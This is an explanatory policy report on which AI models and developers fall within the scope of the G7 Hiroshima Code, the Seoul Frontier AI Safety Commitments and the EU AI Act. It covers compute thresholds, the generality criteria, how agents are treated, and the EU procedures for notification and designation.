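# Which AI Models and Developers the Hiroshima Code, the EU AI Act and the Seoul Commitments Cover

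## What the three instruments say they cover

Three sets of rules for developers of the most capable AI apply across borders: the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the Group of Seven (G7) governments issued in October 2023; the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in May 2024; and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. All three are aimed at roughly the same small group of leading models. But each uses a different name for that group and defines its limits differently, so a developer can fall within the scope of one instrument and outside the scope of another.

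Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, falls under all three instruments, which use different terms. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a public account of how it follows the Hiroshima Code, Anthropic wrote that it makes users aware they are interacting with "an advanced AI system". In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, named Claude 4 Opus as a model whose provider has the duties that come with "systemic risk". The Seoul Commitments, which Anthropic was among the first to sign, use the term "frontier AI". Anthropic's Hiroshima report also uses a similar term, "frontier LLMs" (large language models).

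Strictly, the three names fit the Claude line rather than a single release, since Claude 4 Opus came out in May 2025, a month after the Hiroshima report. Anthropic has since retired Claude 4 Opus and released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). All three texts predate that newer model, so whether they cover it depends on their wording.

Of the three instruments, only the EU AI Act carries penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI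 Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about the duties that apply only to them.

Following one text does not count as complying with another, either. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), which publishes the Hiroshima reports, warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

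### Models, compute, providers and signatories

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is a product built on one or more models, with an interface, tools and safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a model, and the chat service claude.ai is a system that runs on Claude models. The same model can behave differently inside a product. Anthropic tested how often Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when answering political requests. It did so 41.4% of the time with no added instructions and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies standing instructions. An assessor can therefore end up testing different things under a rule about models than under a rule about systems.

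"Foundation model" is an older term for a model that developers can adapt to many uses. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the form for Hiroshima reports, describes both foundation models and general-purpose AI models as machine-learning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as producing text or analysing images, and so fit into many applications. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, pictures or sound.

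A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train it. People often confuse FLOP with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's law. Running 10,000 such chips together at full speed would take less than 12 days, but the training compute would be the same. The European Commission, drawing on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of training a model of that size at tens of millions of euros.

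Under EU law, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can be done through a download, a cloud service, an application that contains the model, or an API, which lets other companies' software call the model.

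A signatory is an organisation that has agreed to a voluntary text. The word needs some care, because the EU has signatories too. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which contains the safety chapter mentioned above, is a tool that providers may use to comply with the Act, and Anthropic announced that it intended to sign. A provider that declines to sign stays within the Act all the same and has to comply some other way. A company that declines to sign the Seoul commitments is simply outside them. (The EU's Code of *Practice* is also a different document from the G7's Code of *Conduct*, a confusion that the drafters might have spared everyone.)

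### The defining sentences

The G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process during Japan's presidency in 2023. On 30 October of that year, its leaders welcomed the finished *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on organisations developing advanced AI systems to commit to applying it. The Code is "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments work out more lasting or more detailed rules.

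The first sentence of the Hiroshima Code addresses organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", among which it counts foundation models and generative AI of the same standard. A bracket then shortens this to "advanced AI systems", the term used in the eleven actions that follow. The short form drops "most", the only word that indicated how advanced a system must be. The G7 gave no compute figure, benchmark score or list of models, and did not explain what a system has to be more advanced than.

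Many AI systems are advanced but not among the most advanced, and in practice the organisers have not applied this distinction strictly. The OECD redesigned the reporting form with small and medium enterprises particularly in mind, and gave companies that only deploy AI applications questions suited to their role (OECD, 2026). Both OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea have submitted reports. These reports are evidence of who wants to take part, but they cannot settle what the Code's first sentence means, because the OECD does not review submissions before publishing them.

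The G7's texts also differ slightly in whom they address. A companion to the Code, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has the same defining words but is addressed to organisations "developing and using" such systems. The Code is addressed only to organisations developing them, although they are asked to apply its actions to "design, development, deployment and use". On a plain reading, a firm that only uses somebody else's advanced system is addressed by the principles but not by the Code.

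The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without each member state having to pass its own version. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Enforcement of those rules began a year later. EU legislators have since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which added a ninth banned practice, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

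The EU AI Act has two tiers for models. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists the defining features of such models, which include "significant generality" and being capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The upper tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are those with "high impact capabilities". Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

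The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision, which is called designation. The models in this tier, called systemic-risk models for short, correspond to the targets of the other two instruments. Experts drafted the European Commission's safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, in connection with the AI summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, 16 companies initially joined, from regions including the US, China, the Middle East and Europe. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The developers themselves voluntarily commit to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to act on it.

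The Seoul commitments also supply a definition, which the G7 did not. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It adds that all references to models or systems in the commitments "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", so signing does not bring all of a company's models and systems under the commitments. A signatory's small translation model is not covered, and a signatory with no frontier models currently has no model to which the commitments apply.

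The European Commission says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture any model able to "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models" to date. The Seoul signatories use the same wording, except with "present" instead of "recorded". The two instruments share the same idea of which models to cover, and the EU's legislators added a numerical threshold to help identify them.

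### Four questions about scope

Any definition of an instrument's coverage has to specify what kind of technology it covers, how capable that technology must be, when coverage begins, and which developers' technology counts. The three texts differ on all four points, and most on those a casual reader is least likely to check.

The three instruments differ in whether they cover AI models, systems or both. The G7's Hiroshima Code uses "systems" as its main term and includes foundation models among them. The Seoul Commitments refer to "models or systems" throughout. The upper tier of the EU AI Act covers only models. The Act defines AI systems separately, broadly as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and regulates them according to their use. These differences in wording may determine whether an instrument covers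 a company that builds a product on another developer's model.

Most of the public argument has been about capability. The Hiroshima Code says only "most advanced", while the Seoul Commitments compare a model with the best existing ones. The EU AI Act also tests for capability, but backs the test with a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can work out its own training compute before the model is finished, whereas a comparison also depends on what other developers have built, so the result can change without the developer doing anything.

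The three instruments start to apply at different points in a system's life. Under the Hiroshima Code, organisations should apply the actions at every stage, starting with design. The Seoul signatories promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Most duties in the EU AI Act depend on placing the model on the market, and the Act excludes models that a developer uses solely for research, development or prototyping before that point. A very capable model can evidently be in use elsewhere well before it reaches the European market. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with far-reaching hacking abilities, and gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies instead of launching it publicly. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the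 EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

The EU AI Act applies to developers whether or not they have agreed to it. According to the *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, it covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or elsewhere. The Seoul commitments are promises and apply only to the organisations that made them. The G7 addressed its Code to every organisation developing advanced AI systems and invited universities, charities and public bodies, as well as companies, to endorse it.

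An official applying the AI Act starts from a model and looks for its provider, whereas someone applying the Seoul commitments starts from the list of signatories and checks whether any of their models is at the frontier. This leaves out equally capable models from companies that never signed.

| | Hiroshima Code | EU AI Act, upper tier | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of object | AI systems, including foundation models | General-purpose AI models | General-purpose AI models or systems |
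| How capable | "Most advanced"; no threshold | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | Equal to or better than the most advanced models |
| From what moment | Design onwards | Mostly from placing on the EU market | Development onwards |
| Whose | Any organisation developing them; voluntary | Any provider on the EU market, wherever based; binding | Signatories only; voluntary |

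## Models, systems and the requirement of generality

Companies rarely sell a bare model, so a rule about models and a rule about systems can point to different companies.

The EU's upper tier covers only models, but the rules for models continue to apply when a developer builds a model into a system, according to ai-act-law.eu's copy of *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. If Anthropic offered a new Claude model in the EU only inside claude.ai, the model would still count as placed on the market, and Anthropic would have the duties for the model as well as any duties for the system.

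Under the Act, a product like claude.ai is a "general-purpose AI system", meaning a system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. The Act has no systemic-risk tier for such systems, so only the model inside the product can be placed in that tier, however capable the product becomes.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that supplies its model outside the EU can still be covered if another firm builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the system arrives there, and the original developer as the model's provider. If that developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the firm selling the system becomes the model's provider instead.

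The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments avoid much of this problem because they name both models and systems. A developer cannot avoid coverage under either text by arguing that its product is a model rather than a system, or the reverse.

The line between a model and a system is also less settled than the AI Act implies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. The AI Act likewise defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. The paper traces much of the confusion to the OECD, whose definitions influenced the EU's. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of some part of the outside world. By 2024 a single OECD document described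 models in five different ways, including as a component of a system and as any function that turns inputs into outputs.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler distinction for today's neural networks, in which the model is the trained parameters and the architecture (the way the network is arranged), and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface. One of their cases shows why the distinction matters to regulators. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the system, but the personal data may already have been embedded in the model.

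### The legal test for generality

Under the EU AI Act, only a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk, so the definition of a general-purpose model limits both tiers. That definition is point 63 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The model must display significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be capable of being integrated by others into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the model is placed on the market.

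The definition also mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without people labelling the answers. This phrase follows the word "including", so it describes a typical case and is not a requirement. The rest of the definition is qualitative, and the legislators did not specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them.

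Under a recital of the EU AI Act, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. The European Commission's guidelines build on this. Their indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Language here can be text or audio, text includes computer code, and audio includes speech.

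The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. For many large language models, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the words or fragments of words on which the developer trains the model). The Commission thought it unworkable to list every task a general model should be able to do, and it wanted something that small companies could check easily. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality all the same. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure.

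The figure comes from eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute the Commission estimated at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It matches the recital's billion parameters only loosely. The largest model had the least training compute and falls below the threshold. The smallest has well under a billion parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the largest model.

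### From 10^22 to 10^23

The AI Office originally proposed a threshold ten times lower. Its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP and could generate text or images. The provider could rebut this presumption with evidence.

The Commission explained the increase in a footnote to the final guidelines. Several of the examples behind the draft figure were models below 10^23 FLOP that universities and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. The change matters most for small models, such as a language model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have been presumed general under the draft but does not meet the final criterion.

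The Commission also changed the list of outputs. A model that generated only speech fell outside the draft's presumption, although good benchmark results could still bring it in. The final criterion counts speech as language. It also covers only models that generate images from text, whereas the draft covered any model that could generate images.

The AI Office's draft guidelines listed a model trained only on code as out of scope, reasoning that coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example and count code as text. That seems wise, since a good coding model can write software, find its faults, explain it and translate it between programming languages, and whether that is one task or several depends on how finely one divides the work. But the change also removes the only example of a model that does many things within a single field.

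### When the number is not enough

The criterion is only indicative. The Commission accepts that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP may "exceptionally" not be general-purpose, and that a model trained with less may still be general-purpose. The guidelines illustrate the first exception with hypothetical models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
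|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | Not if this is all it does well |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | Not if this is all it does well |
| Generates music and sung lyrics from a prompt | Yes | Not if this is all it does well |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission | Not if this is all it does well |
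| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

Speech transcription is the clearest case. The model meets both parts of the criterion, because it produces text and has ample training compute, but it is plainly not general. The Commission also wrote that a model that sharpens pictures passes, which is odd, because such a model starts from a picture and so should fail a criterion limited to text-to-image models. The AI Office's draft had a nearly identical example, written when the criterion still covered images of any kind, and the Commission seems to have carried it over without adjusting the reasoning.

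In each case the decision ultimately depends on whether the model can do only "a narrow set of tasks", and the guidelines provide no way to measure that. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes a method. It scores a model in four areas of ability: attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It then combines the scores into a single measure of generality. The Joint Research Centre says the expert work behind its studies informed the guidelines, but the Commission has so far said only that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

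### A genome model under the three definitions

Biological models are harder to classify than transcription models because they can be both narrow and hazardous. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a model that works with DNA sequences instead of text. Researchers can use it to predict which mutations are harmful and to draft new genetic sequences. As a precaution against misuse, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

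Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and the Arc Institute trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The approximation in the Commission's guidelines gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is rough because the formula is meant for a network design called the transformer, and Evo 2 uses a different design. The result is still more than 20 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, published a figure of the same order, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, for the largest version of its model ESM3.

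Evo 2 meets the compute threshold, but it is less clear whether it generates "language". Its output is DNA written as a string of letters, which could literally be called text. However, the Commission singled out language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and people cannot converse with Evo 2 in DNA. None of the guidelines' examples is biological. The closest is probably the weather model, which also learns the patterns of a natural system and which the Commission says does not meet the criterion.

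A model that fails the criterion can still qualify if it is in fact general. Evo 2's developers might concede that it performs distinct tasks within genetics, since predicting the effect of a mutation differs from drafting a genome. But other examples from the Commission suggest that the Commission would not consider these a wide range of tasks. One example is a music model that composes, sings and presumably writes for several instruments, and the Commission would still call it narrow if it did only music. Evo 2 is therefore probably not a general-purpose AI model under EU law.

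According to *Recital 111*, the European Commission's power to designate models for the upper tier applies to general-purpose AI models. If Evo 2 is not one, the Commission cannot designate it, however dangerous it or a successor turns out to be.

The Seoul commitments also exclude a genome model, and more directly, because their definition of frontier AI covers only general-purpose AI. The model would be excluded even if its developer had signed. Google has signed, for example, but the commitments do not cover its AlphaFold model, which predicts protein structures.

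The Hiroshima Code does not require a model to be general. The G7 introduced foundation models and generative AI systems with the word "including", so the Code can cover other systems too. Evo 2 may not perform a wide enough range of tasks to be a foundation model in the OECD's sense, but it does generate new content. The first of the Code's eleven actions also asks developers to attend to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways advanced systems can "lower barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons. Given that concern, it would be strange to read the Code as excluding models that specialise in biology.

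It is uncertain whether the Hiroshima Code covers Evo 2, because the G7 did not specify whether a system has to be among the most advanced of its own kind or among the most advanced of all. Evo 2 was a leading genome model when it came out, but it never rivaled the leading chatbots, so under the stricter reading the Code would not cover it either.

### An agent on someone else's model

An agent is an AI product that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing answers. Its ability comes partly from the model and partly from the tools it can use and its scaffolding, the software that breaks a job into steps, keeps notes and feeds results back to the model. Suppose a small company pays for access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an API and, without training anything itself, builds an agent that can carry out a week's office work with little supervision. Whether the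 company's scaffolding counts toward coverage depends on the instrument.

In the EU, the company is a "downstream provider", the Act's term for the provider of a system with a model built into it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April 2026 that agents are covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems.

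This leaves the company with the rules for systems, such as the ban on harmful manipulation and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic, as the provider of the model, has the upper tier's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

Building the scaffolding involves no training, so it adds nothing to the model's training compute. A company could double what an agent can do without moving the underlying model any closer to 10^25 FLOP. But the tools a model has access to and its level of autonomy are among the factors in a designation, and the European Commission has stated that they "can be decisive". When a provider argues that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, the Commission strongly advises it to include information about expected tool use. The provider of a systemic-risk model also has to consider how others might use the model in agents.

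Because all of these routes apply to the model, the duties can fall on a developer that had no part in making it more capable. If an outside company's scaffolding made a mid-sized model as capable as the leading ones, the Commission could designate the model. The model's developer would then take on the new duties, while the company that built the scaffolding would remain outside the upper tier. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety of agents.

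The Seoul definition handles this case better, at least on paper. It compares a system, including its tools, with the most advanced *models*, and does not suggest that those models have tools too. An agent could therefore meet the definition even if its underlying model would not meet it alone. In the text that AGORA holds, the signatories also promised to consider the context in which they develop and deploy a model when they assess its risks. These commitments apply to the small company in the example only if it has signed them.

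Agents fit best under the Hiroshima Code, which is mainly about systems. The G7 asked developers to examine "the effects of system interaction and tool use", including the capacity to control physical systems. The company has developed a system rather than only used someone else's, so the Code applies directly to it if the agent is among the most advanced systems.

A Chinese criminal case gives some support to assessing the whole system. The developers of AlienChat, a companion app, were on trial for producing obscene material, and the court had to decide whether the app or the underlying model was to blame. According to Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the developers because components they had added to the system had led the model to produce the material. A rule covering only the model would not have applied to those components.

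### Whether risk follows generality

The main argument for limiting scope to general models is that other companies can build one into thousands of products, often without being able to inspect it, and a fault in the model then appears in all of them. The European Commission gives this as the reason providers of such models have a particular responsibility. A weather model has fewer kinds of customer, and they know what they are buying it for. A generality requirement also spares developers of large but harmless specialised models much paperwork.

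Another argument comes from the structure of the Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use. If a narrow tool has a dangerous use, legislators can deal with that use, but only if they have listed it. Mayer Brown's summary of the Act's high-risk uses includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. Designing a pathogen does not fit any of these.

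One objection to requiring generality is that severe harm may need only one ability. A model that could design a more transmissible virus would be just as dangerous if it lacked unrelated abilities. But the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow model can threaten public health on a large scale without posing a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

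Defenders of the requirement can answer that generality affects risk. A genome model produces a sequence, and turning it into an organism takes a laboratory and the skill to use one. A general model can guide a beginner through many of the steps, so it may enable more people to make a weapon. This is a fair reason to prioritise general models, but a weaker reason to exclude specialised ones, because skilled people can also do harm and are best placed to use a genome model.

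The requirement is therefore easier to defend for the EU's lower tier, where much of the purpose is to give other companies the information they need to build on a model. The upper tier is meant to address severe harm, and generality is a poor way to select models for that. Agents make it even less suitable, since a general model can operate a specialised one as a tool and supply some of the expertise that its user lacks. The provider of a general model in the upper tier would have to consider such a combination when assessing systemic risk, but the developer of the genome model would not.

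## How the EU decides that a model carries systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly that it is as capable as the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

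The legal test is what a model can do, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet that test and stays in the systemic-risk tier unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Using less compute does not by itself exclude a model. On a literal reading, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that performed as well as the leading models would also be in the tier.

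Nobody can yet apply that part of the test with much confidence, because the Commission still has to specify the tools in further legislation and seems not to have done so. Between September 2024 and June 2025, a pool of outside experts worked on methods for telling when a model might pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission (2025), but their reports are only advisory. For now, under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if training compute exceeds a threshold, which differs for new and modified models. A developer whose very capable model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP can therefore wait for the Commission to notice the model.

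Providers of models with systemic risk have duties beyond those that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Article 55, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models and the hardware against cyberattack. Those whose models are openly licensed lose some exemptions.

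The AI Omnibus, which EU legislators adopted in July 2026, appears not to have changed these rules. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 has no amendment marks on Articles 51 and 52, and the duties in Articles 53 to 55 and the designation criteria in Annex XIII have the same wording as in 2024.

### Notifying the Commission

The provider starts the procedure by notifying the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, it must do so without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the capability condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know this in advance, because they have to plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity for them.

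For this reason the Commission asks providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. For example, a developer that decides on 1 March to do a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP from April to August should notify the Commission by 15 March, before the model exists.

The notification must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, but the Commission expects it to keep tracking its compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life. If the developer in the example had planned 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decided in July to extend the training past 10^25, the two weeks would start in July.

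If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have notified it about but didn't, it can designate the model as carrying systemic risk and fine the provider. It may well learn of the model from insiders or customers. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers and another for companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

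### Arguing against classification

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics should "exceptionally" keep it out of the upper tier. The provider must prove this, and the standard is high. If the provider disputes that the model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will assess whether its arguments are supported well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

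The most promising argument is that the model used a lot of compute without becoming one of the most advanced. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on ability:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
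- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output
- the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the required level of ability can rise as those models improve. It also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. If two models had equally mediocre benchmark results, one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a better chance of exclusion than one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

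Providers have to submit their arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts, when they know least about the model. Their evidence may therefore consist largely of forecasts extrapolated from smaller models. To guard against optimistic forecasts, the Commission requires a provider whose arguments it accepts to notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

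A provider could also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for exclusion, because in its view the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. This seems right, since a provider released from the upper tier because of its safeguards would also be released from the duty to maintain them. The provider would therefore have to argue that the model is harmless for some other reason, but the Commission gives no example of such a model, and it is hard to think of one.

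Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts the arguments or rejects them. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties still apply while it waits.

| What the Commission does | When the upper tier's duties apply |
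|---|---|
| Rejects the provider's arguments | From the moment the model met the capability condition, with no pause during the dispute |
| Accepts the provider's arguments | Until the provider learns of the decision |
| Designates a model under Annex XIII | From the moment the provider learns of the decision |
| Designates a model whose provider wrongly failed to notify | From the moment the model met the capability condition |

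A provider that correctly argues that its model carries no systemic risk must still meet the obligations for systemic-risk models until the Commission accepts the argument. Even after accepting it, the Commission can designate the same model as carrying systemic risk under Annex XIII.

The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, and again six months after any refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. Such reasons should not be hard to find for an older model, because newer models will have overtaken it.

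Article 52 provides no such review for a model classified through the compute presumption. Its provider can contest the classification when notifying the Commission, but the article doesn't mention a later opportunity to do so once other models have surpassed it. A provider might argue that high-impact capabilities are relative, so a model that no longer matches the most advanced models no longer has them. The Commission's view that the level changes over time supports this. But Article 52 doesn't set out how a provider would establish it, and a cautious provider will presumably keep complying for as long as the model is on sale.

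### Designation and the criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full.

| Criterion | Detail in the Annex |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No figure |
| Quality or size of the training data | Measured in tokens, for example |
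| Training compute | In FLOP, or inferred from cost, time or energy use |
| Kinds of input and output | Includes the state of the art for each kind, and special kinds such as biological sequences |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | Includes tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| Impact on the EU market through reach | Presumed at 10,000 or more registered business users established in the EU |
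| Number of registered end-users | No figure |

Passing 10,000 business users only creates a presumption about a model's reach, which is one of seven criteria, whereas passing 10^25 FLOP puts the model in the upper tier unless the provider successfully argues otherwise. After the business-user presumption is triggered, the Commission still has to make "an overall assessment of the criteria", according to Recital 111 in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Annex assigns no weights to the criteria and does not specify how many a model has to meet. The business-user threshold is also easier to reach than it looks, because it counts firms to which the provider has made the model available, whether or not they use it much.

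The criteria mention biological sequences, evidently because legislators thought that a model's ability to read or write DNA could matter to systemic risk. But the Commission can apply the criteria only to general-purpose models, which excludes a specialist genome model such as Evo 2. The mention could still count toward a finding of systemic risk for a general chatbot also trained on genetic data.

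A hypothetical language model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP illustrates how designation could work below the threshold. Its training compute is 40 times the Commission's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model but less than half of what would trigger the presumption of systemic risk, so the provider has only the lower tier's duties and does not have to notify the Commission. The model matches the leading ones on difficult benchmarks, can work alone for hours with a web browser and a code editor, and has 12,000 registered business users in the EU.

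The model's benchmark results, autonomy, tools and reach would all weigh in favour of designation, while its training compute, and perhaps its number of parameters, would weigh against it. The Commission could probably designate the model on its capabilities alone, since the test in Article 51 is whether they are equivalent to high-impact ones, and this model performs as well as the leading models. The provider's new duties would begin on the day it learned of the decision, when the model might already have been on the market for a year.

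A model with as many customers but much less ability is a harder case. Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", but point (a) sets out only capabilities, so it gives no impact to compare with. Recital 111 is clearer because it makes the comparison with the models that the threshold captures. On that reading, the Commission would ask whether the model affects the EU market as much as a typical model above 10^25 FLOP.

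The provider could still reasonably object that systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose such a risk, however widely it is used. But the legislators also wrote "or an impact" and made reach a separate criterion, and both would be largely pointless if only capabilities counted. The Commission would have a stronger case if it designated a widely used model that was also not far behind the most advanced ones.

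The scientific panel has had little time to issue alerts that could lead the European Commission to designate a model. In early August 2026, the Commission wrote that the panel had "recently held its first meeting". The panel has 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. Its tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk and helping to develop ways of evaluating what models can do, a part of the capability test that the Commission has yet to specify.

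### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which amends details of existing legislation and which the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 provides for such acts when they are necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

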